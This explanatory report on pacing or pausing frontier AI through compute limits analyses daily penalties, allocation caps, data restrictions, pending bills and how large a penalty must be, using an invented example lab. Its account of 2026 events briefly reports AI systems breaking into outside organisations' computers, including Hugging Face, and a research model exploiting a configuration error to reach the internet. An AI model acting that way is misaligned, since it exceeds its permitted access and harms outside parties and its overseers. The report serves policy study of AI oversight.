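# Restricting computing power to slow or pause AI: daily penalties, smaller compute allocations and limits on shared data

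## Slowing AI by restricting computing power: the basic ideas

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. A government could slow the arrival of new models, or stop it for a time, by making this computing power, known as "compute", more expensive or scarcer. Researchers have discussed the idea for some years. It entered mainstream politics in the summer of 2026, when AI systems under test at several companies broke into the computers of outside organisations, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development.

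### What a frontier lab does with its chips

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training runs are the largest single jobs its chips do. In pretraining, the long first stage, software adjusts a model's numerical settings until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous dataset. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that scored well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

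Before a large training run, a lab's researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments, which also need chips. After training, the model needs chips to answer customers' requests, a process called inference. Across a whole business, inference can use more computing power than training. Google estimated that inference took 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Safety research and monitoring models in use also require computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

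Limiting compute slows the development of new models because labs have made progress largely by using more of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget would have increased its compute 37- to 90-fold over the same period. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from higher spending, which a regulator can restrict.

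The returns on that spending have been fairly regular. Studies of "scaling laws" found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's prediction error by about the same percentage. Halving a lab's compute therefore mostly delays what its models can do, rather than halving it. On the six-month trend, a lab that may use only half the compute it had planned reaches each size of training run about six months late. After that it moves at its old speed for as long as its stock of chips keeps growing, so a regulator who wants a lasting slowdown must stop the growth or keep tightening the limit. Better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute, shorten the delay, although a lab with fewer chips for experiments will probably find them more slowly. Particular skills are harder to predict than prediction error, so nobody can tell exactly which abilities a limit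 would postpone.

### Why compute, when a lab also needs data and algorithms

Sastry and colleagues, who included OpenAI researchers and academics, argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else a lab needs.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading type at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and a data centre of that kind needs permits, power lines and a very large building. Satellite images will usually reveal the data centre, but not what the chips inside are computing, and a determined builder might hide one underground.

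Computing power is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip doing one lab's work also cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because once someone publishes a dataset or method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

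An inspector can also measure compute by counting chips, looking up their speed and multiplying by the hours they ran. The supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Those figures date from early 2024 or before and may have changed since.

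The same paper also rates the other ingredients of AI development, and the trained model that comes out at the end. Its ratings for three of the properties are:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

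These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the low ones for the trained model matter a good deal because a finished model is a file that a thief or a careless owner can spread widely. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training did, perhaps a few dozen. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on the use of models would miss too much unless governments also had some control over their development, which needs the most compute.

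They acknowledged three weaknesses. Developers might learn to spread a training run over many small sites, making it harder to detect. Algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Some narrow models, in biology for instance, could be dangerous with very little compute, and limits aimed at industrial-scale computing would not cover them.

### Pausing, pacing and three ways to bring them about

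People often confuse pausing AI with pacing it. A pause is a halt to work that raises the capability of frontier models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means slowing the arrival of more capable models without necessarily halting work on them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. On that definition, a pause is the extreme case of pacing. The simplest way the group proposes to impose a pause is to make labs spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training. Even then, engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

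A regulator who wants either result can use three measures. A daily penalty makes forbidden work more expensive by charging the lab for each day it continues. An allocation limit reduces the compute available for capability research, which covers training, experiments and anything else meant to make models more capable. A restriction on shared data limits a different input by closing off a dataset or platform that several organisations use.

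An imaginary lab has 100,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour to run. All the figures are invented. The lab uses 40,000 chips for a 100-day training run, 15,000 for experiments, 35,000 for customers' requests and 10,000 for safety research. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training run will take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator steps in on day 40, when the run still needs 60 days and $115 million worth of computing.

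Under a penalty of $1 million a day, finishing the run costs $175 million instead of $115 million. The lab can't recover the roughly $77 million it has already spent, so its managers will carry on if they think the finished model is worth more than $175 million to them. The penalty doesn't physically stop them, and they may even hurry. By moving the 15,000 experiment chips onto the run, they could finish in about 44 days and save $16 million in penalties.

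Suppose instead that the regulator limits capability research to 20% of the lab's chips, down from the 55% that training and experiments had been using. If the lab gives its whole allowance of 20,000 chips to the run, the remaining work takes 120 days instead of 60 (assuming the run slows in proportion to the cut in chips), and the experiments stop. The lab can use the other 35,000 chips to serve paying customers or do safety research, which reduces its loss. It cannot pay to exceed the limit, but because the limit is a share, it could double its allowance by doubling its stock of chips. Only an absolute cap would prevent this. The limit also needs a sanction to enforce it, and a daily penalty is an obvious candidate, so the first two levers may well work together.

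The effect of restricting data depends almost entirely on timing. Suppose the lab had planned to finish the run by training on scientific records from a shared platform, and the platform's operator refuses access on day 40. If the lab has already downloaded the records, the run continues unaffected. If it was downloading them during the run, it has to find a substitute, reuse older material or accept a weaker model. Either way, the lab can still use its chips for other capability research.

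### Where matters stand in December 2026

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter, covered in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that called for a halt to the development of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had a more modest aim. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it at first, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. As the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they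 were asking for the means to slow down to be prepared, not for an immediate slowdown.

The signatories' difficulty was competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the heads of the labs were coming to believe a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. This is the usual argument for having an outside authority impose the restrictions.

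Some labs have briefly paused some of their training. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security and monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run, though smaller training continued. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered RL training and the internal use of frontier models, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October.

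In an essay published in September, Amodei proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access like an employee's), that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law that included a waiting period before a powerful new model may help to build its successors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considered having the law pace the frontier by limiting the compute that companies devote to raising capabilities, but preferred barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety measures had caught up.

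The second essay came with an announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if safety work fell short by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will probably lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress, because its smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

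Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, think slowing down is not enough. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said (Common Dreams, 2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could give companies official permission to continue dangerous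 development.

The disagreement is partly about scope. Amodei's claim that a halt is "infeasible" is most persuasive if the halt would have to bind China too. The AI Futures Project holds that the US government could require pacing by American labs today with essentially no further preparation, which would make a domestic pause a matter of political will. Whether a halt is desirable depends more on how far one trusts safety work to keep up. On that question, Westover and Sheffield's objection seems to weaken the case for the capability thresholds that Amodei favours. It weakens the case for compute limits less, since an inspector can count chips without first determining how dangerous a model is.

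The labs themselves decided on all of the 2026 training pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to halt and for how long, and OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the ones that affected its live safeguards. The evaluators said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

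Two US government interventions in 2026 restricted who could use finished AI models, but neither stopped a lab from training the next one. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive, which Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as an order to halt foreign access to the company's strongest models. Anthropic suspended the two models entirely for several weeks to comply, and officials' findings later forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported.

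As of early December, no regulator or court appears to have ordered a frontier lab to stop training. The nearest thing to a compulsory halt is a request before a Florida court. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an order against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would bar the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. This is narrower than the headline of Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, suggests. A late-October account, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, mentions the request but no ruling.

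## Daily fines in present and proposed law

In 2025, two US senators proposed a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, the same amount the imaginary lab paid to continue its training run. Their penalty was for avoiding a government evaluation programme, not for training as such. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York rely on one-off fines instead. Most of the evidence on how companies react to daily penalties therefore comes from other fields, where authorities have fined companies such as Microsoft and Twitter by the day.

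### Fines, daily penalties and compute charges

A one-off fine punishes a company for something it has already done. Under a daily penalty, the amount owed each day can stay fixed or rise over time. A compute charge is a tax or fee on each unit of compute a company uses, owed even if the company has broken no rule.

| | What triggers it | When it stops | Does paying make continued training lawful? |
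|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fine | A finding that the company broke a rule | When the company has paid | No, but charging more usually takes a new case |
| Fixed daily penalty | A violation that continues, often past a deadline | When the company complies | No |
| Escalating daily penalty | The same, with a daily sum that rises | When the company complies | No |
| Compute charge | Any use of compute that the charge covers | When that use stops | Yes, unless another rule forbids it |

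A lab that pays a daily penalty is still breaking the law, so a court may be able to order it to stop, whereas a lab that has paid a compute charge has met its obligation. US tax law adds to the difference, because companies generally can't deduct penalties from their taxable income but can deduct most business taxes and fees.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The tax might leave the companies with less money but, unlike a compute charge, it wouldn't make another day of training more expensive.

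A fixed daily penalty deters most strongly at the start. On day 40, the imaginary lab has 60 days of training left, so a penalty of $1 million a day adds $60 million to the cost of finishing. By day 70, only $30 million of that remains. If the managers thought the run worth continuing on day 40, they have even more reason to continue on day 70, provided nothing else has changed.

Suppose the penalty starts at $250,000 a day and doubles every week. The first four weeks cost about $26 million, slightly less than under the fixed penalty, but the full 60 days cost about $702 million. Because nearly all of that comes after the fourth week, the managers still have a strong reason to stop the run then. They also have a strong reason to finish sooner. If they move their 15,000 experiment chips onto the run and finish in 44 days, the total penalty falls to about $142 million.

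A compute charge doesn't reward hurrying. At $1 per chip-hour, the rest of the run costs $57.6 million whether the lab takes 60 days or 44. But a charge on all compute also falls on safety research and customers' requests, unless the law exempts them and inspectors can tell the uses apart.

Another weakness of daily penalties on training is that the violation ends when the run does, so the lab stops paying but keeps the model it was forbidden to make. A legislature could fix this by continuing the penalty until the lab deletes the model or hands it over for safekeeping.

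### Existing AI laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties its largest fines to a company's turnover. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind most chatbots, up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which a penalty of €1 million a day would take 600 days to reach.

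The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules on these models, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Act doesn't list halting a training run among the measures the Commission can request, although the Commission might try to request it under the Act's broader provision for measures to reduce serious risks.

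The Commission probably could not impose daily fines. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a daily or otherwise recurring penalty, in a sentence on how to set the amount. But unlike EU competition law, it sets no rate for such payments and does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them. A provider that holds out may still pay more, because the duration of a violation can increase an ordinary fine, but it won't know how much more until the fine is set.

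California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets much lower maximum penalties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements about risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own published safety framework. SB 53 has no clause that makes each further day a new violation. If a lab promised in its framework to halt training when a model reached some level of risk, but kept training for two more months, a court might well treat this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

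New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, lawmakers cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The maximum penalty is higher for repeat violations but does not rise with each day a violation continues. Like SB 53, the act mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a developer that meets those duties can train a model of any size.

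### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and details of how they trained the system. They could not deploy the system until they had done so. Violating any of these duties would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

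The bill sets a minimum daily penalty but no maximum, and it has no schedule for raising the penalty. It also does not specify whether a developer that both withholds its code and deploys its model owes one daily penalty or two.

Training isn't among the forbidden acts, so a company that cooperates can keep training. The duty to cooperate can begin early, because a company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. "Deploy" covers only releasing, selling or giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. This is a large omission for anyone worried about AI systems that help build their successors, because a lab could finish a model and use it internally to speed up its own research without deploying it.

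The bill doesn't make clear whether it covers a system before training passes the threshold. It applies to a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the imaginary lab's run doesn't pass that point until day 73. A lab that refused to cooperate on day 40 could argue that no covered system existed yet. But the bill also includes companies that are only starting a run, which suggests that the drafters wanted to cover unfinished systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft from Representative Jay Obernolte with a similar threshold, is clearer about which training counts toward the limit. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't stay under the limit by treating each stage as a separate system.

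Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called a penalty of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". That seems optimistic if the penalty has to outweigh the value of a frontier model. For the imaginary lab, it is about half the daily cost of the chips used in the training run. It could still be enough to make a company hand over documents, which would cost much less than abandoning a model.

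The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes a wider draft bill with an evaluation programme of the same name, which would also be in the Department of Energy and compulsory for developers of advanced systems.

### Daily penalties outside AI

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, the European Commission may charge a company that disobeys a decision a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay. A company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion takes in an average of €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million a day.

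The threat of daily penalties alone may have had some effect on Apple. In April 2025 the Commission fined the company €500 million for preventing app developers from freely directing customers to offers outside its App Store. It gave Apple 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties. Apple announced new terms on the last day, but also challenged the decision in court.

Microsoft didn't give in to the threat of daily penalties under an older competition rule with the same 5% limit. In March 2004 the Commission fined it €497 million and ordered it to give rival makers of server software the technical information they needed to work with Windows. In November 2005 the Commission, still dissatisfied, threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day from mid-December. The following July it charged Microsoft €280.5 million for 187 days of delay, or €1.5 million a day, and raised the possible penalty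 to €3 million a day.

Microsoft improved the documentation but kept charging royalties that the Commission considered unreasonable. It cut them sharply in October 2007, a month after losing its main court case, which suggests that the loss mattered at least as much as the daily penalty. The Commission later imposed another €899 million for the period before the cut, which a court reduced to €860 million. In all, Microsoft delayed for 675 days after the penalty began, in which time the imaginary lab would have finished its run more than ten times, and paid about €1.14 billion for the delay.

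US environmental law also counts violations by the day, but courts generally calculate the total penalty afterwards. The Clean Air Act set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 per day for each violation, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $124,426 by January 2025. In setting the actual penalty, a judge considers factors such as the company's size, its efforts to comply and what it gained by breaking the rules.

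Courts can set penalties far below the maximum. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over illegal emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas. In 2017 a federal judge found 16,386 days of violations, counting a day more than once if several violations fell on it. The maximum penalty was about $573 million. The judge estimated that Exxon had gained roughly $14 million by delaying improvements and set the penalty at $19.95 million, or about $1,200 per day of violation. Exxon appealed, and in 2021 the judge reduced the penalty to $14.25 million. A lab's managers could not easily predict such a penalty while deciding whether to continue a run, and they might reasonably expect a court to reduce it.

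Escalating penalties are rarer, but US judges sometimes use them against parties that disobey court orders. In early 2023, Twitter delayed complying with a warrant prosecutors had obtained for data from Donald Trump's account. Judge Beryl Howell set a penalty of $50,000 for the first day, doubling daily. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000. At the same rate, ten days would have cost about $51 million and twenty days about $52 billion.

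Twitter's quick compliance is weak evidence that a similar penalty would stop a training run. The company already had the data and could hand it over within hours at almost no cost, whereas a lab that abandons a run loses a model it may value at billions of dollars. The case better indicates how the Hawley-Blumenthal penalty might work, since that too would mostly punish a refusal to hand things over. The case also shows that a court can impose a steep penalty within days when the order is clear and the violation is easy to prove.

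### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, has no daily penalty. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists two punishments for violating or trying to circumvent either measure. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution, meaning the company would lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. The summary lists no warning, fine or temporary suspension.

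*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

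This threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The imaginary lab's run passes it on day 8, after about $14 million of computing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same figure, 10²⁵, poses systemic risk, but the main consequence there is extra safety duties. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company far smaller than OpenAI or Google could risk dissolution for a single training run.

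The permanent ban is less precisely defined. When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, their summary covered systems that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the bill as introduced, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity. The later wording is somewhat narrower, but experts could still disagree about whether a particular model met it, which is more serious when the penalty is dissolution rather than a fine.

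Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Whether penalties should start low

The main theoretical case for graduated penalties comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones. After that it suspends the company's licence and, at the top of the pyramid, revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator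 moves back down.

Their argument rests on the fact that companies obey rules for different reasons. Some managers want to do the right thing, and a regulator that punishes their first mistake may lose their goodwill. Others act out of self-interest and will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. Since a regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with, it starts gently and chooses its next step based on how the company responds. The gentle steps work partly because companies know the regulator can take severe ones.

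Ayres and Braithwaite also warned against giving a regulator only a drastic sanction, because officials will hesitate to use it for anything but the worst violations, and companies will notice. The Sanders-Casar bill seems open to this criticism. It is hard to imagine a court dissolving Google, with its search engine and email service, because one team's training run slightly exceeded 10²⁵ operations. A prosecutor could instead charge the people responsible, and judges could vary their sentences, since they could give less than 20 years in prison. But a company that had already broken the pause would face no heavier penalty for going on to build superintelligence, so it would have less reason to stop.

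The pyramid works best when a regulator and a company deal with each other repeatedly and each violation does limited harm. A factory that discharges slightly too much waste can receive a warning this month and a fine the next. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating step by step may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic, and a regulator may need to go straight to the higher levels. Sanders and Casar reason similarly when they compare the prison terms they propose to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If one model could do irreversible damage, a regulator might not get the chance to escalate after a first violation.

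How far this objection applies depends on the violation. The pyramid was designed for violations like a late safety report, and Obernolte's draft has something like its lower levels. Licensed outside assessors would examine the largest developers and prescribe corrective action where their safeguards fell short. A forbidden training run is harder to classify. Most of the danger probably comes when someone uses the model, steals it or loses control of it, so there may be time for a warning during the run. But that time is short, and nobody can be sure in advance when it ends. If the run had 60 days left, two 30-day notices would give the lab enough time to finish. For such violations, it makes more sense to start with an immediate order to stop, backed by a daily penalty that rises quickly, and to keep prison and dissolution for those who defy the order.

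## How large a daily penalty would have to be

How high a daily penalty should start and how quickly it should rise depend on what another day of training is worth to the lab. Regulators can't look that number up, but for the largest labs, a rough guess based on company accounts and press reports from late 2026 is tens of millions of dollars a day.

### When a lab stops

A lab whose managers care only about money will stop when

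p × F > V

F is the penalty for another day, p is the probability that the lab pays it, and V is what the day is worth to the lab.

The probability p is the chance that the regulator both detects a forbidden run and collects the penalty. If the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the run and, once it does, an 80% chance of collecting the money after all appeals, p is 0.4. The lab's managers will then treat a penalty of $1 million as if it were $400,000, and a lab that values a day of the run at $10 million will stop only if the daily penalty exceeds $25 million. Delay weakens the penalty further. If the lab discounts future costs at 10% a year, a penalty paid after five years of litigation deters it only about 62% as much as one paid immediately.

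V depends on whether the lab has been ordered to wait or to stop permanently. If it must wait, V is the cost of having the model a day later. If it must stop permanently, it loses the model, so its managers will compare the total penalty for the remaining days with the value of the finished model.

V also depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. A lab with more customers than it can serve loses less by stopping training, because it can use the training chips to serve them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But Anthropic also warns investors that some of its infrastructure could prove poorly suited if its needs change.

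The lab's lead over its rivals is probably the largest part of V and the hardest to observe. A lead has no market price. Its value depends on how close the managers think their rivals are, how readily customers switch, and whether a better model will speed up the lab's own research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as its core business plan in the prospectus for its share sale, and claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A manager who believes this could put an enormous value on a few weeks' lead.

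OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. If its managers think that finishing a model a month late would reduce the company's value by 1%, each day is worth about $417 million to them. At 0.1%, each day is worth about $42 million. An outsider can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth, and the lab has reasons to exaggerate the loss while a legislature is debating a pause and to understate it once a court is calculating what the lab gained by breaking the rules.

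Labs' spending is better evidence than their claims of how much a day of computing is worth to them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $33 million a day, and Anthropic presumably expected to get at least as much back. This is an average across all its research, so a day of its most important run may be worth much more.

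Anthropic has also paid extra to avoid waiting. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of this compute in the third quarter, or $54 million a day. If the premium was 50%, which is only a guess, the company paid about $18 million a day extra to have the chips sooner. Some of those chips were for customers rather than research.

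The revenue a company loses when a model disappoints is another rough guide to how large the penalty would have to be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) attributes much of OpenAI's slow growth in October and November to the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue ended November nearly 20% below its internal forecast, a gap of up to $34 million a day. That is lost revenue rather than lost profit, and the model was probably not the only cause. All three figures are crude, but none is close to $1 million a day.

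### One million dollars a day against a lab's revenue

In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, or $192 million a day. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) lowered the figure to $50 billion. Hindustan Times gives the same figure for the end of November. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from the company's own unaudited accounts.

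| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 billion a year (annualised) | $17.0 billion in the third quarter |
| Revenue per day | $137 million | $184 million |
| $1 million a day as a share of revenue | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% of daily revenue | $6.8 million | $9.2 million |
| 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

The columns are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's annualised figure projects recent sales over a year. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $109 million a day, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past.

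The last two rows use the maximum rates in EU law for daily penalties on large platforms and for fines on providers of general-purpose AI models. A fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue. A lab that expects no larger fine, and believes the forbidden model will raise its revenue by 3% for a year, would expect to roughly break even before other costs.

OpenAI and Anthropic could each pay $1 million a day, or $92 million a quarter, without much trouble. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, which the penalty would have increased by less than 1%. It would have increased Anthropic's much smaller operating loss, $567 million, by 16%. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed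 and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would cover the penalty for about 400 years.

### Doubling the penalty every week

A penalty that starts at $1 million a day and doubles every week grows as follows.

| Week | Daily penalty | Total by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $7 million |
| 4 | $8 million | $105 million |
| 6 | $32 million | $441 million |
| 8 | $128 million | $1.8 billion |
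| 9 | $256 million | $3.6 billion |
| 14 | $8.2 billion | $115 billion |

Six weeks of violation cost $441 million, or a little over three days of OpenAI's revenue. The daily penalty first exceeds either company's daily revenue in the ninth week. Revenue indicates what the companies can afford, but a day of training may be worth more or less to them, so they might stop earlier or later. If a day of training is worth $33 million to a lab and the lab is certain to pay, the daily penalty passes that value in week 7. If the probability of paying, p, is only 0.4, the expected daily penalty passes it in week 8.

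By then the imaginary lab, which had 60 days of training left, is nearly finished. Continuing at its planned speed would cost it $2.8 billion in penalties, but hurrying to finish in 44 days would again cut the total sharply, to $569 million. Managers who expect to finish before the penalties rise steeply have little reason to stop at the beginning.

This is a serious weakness when labs are only a few months apart. A lab eight weeks ahead of its closest rival could stop for eight weeks and lose its whole lead, or keep training and pay $1.8 billion, about 13 days of OpenAI's revenue. Most managers would surely consider paying. The penalty would eventually become too large to pay, but Anthropic's $146.6 billion would last until day 100.

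A smaller penalty could be enough if every lab has to stop at once, because a lab loses much less ground when its rivals stop too. Suppose a day of training is worth $100 million to a lab if its rivals continue and $30 million if they stop. An expected penalty of $50 million a day will stop the lab only if it expects the others to stop. A regulator could make compliance more likely by ordering all the labs to stop on the same day and showing each one evidence that the others had. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

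### What a compute charge would cost

A compute charge would work out differently, because the amount depends on how many chips a lab uses. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the rental price of an Nvidia H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose the imaginary lab's 100,000 chips are all H100s, and the government doubles their cost with a charge of $2.74 per chip-hour. The lab then owes

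100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2.74 = $6.6 million a day

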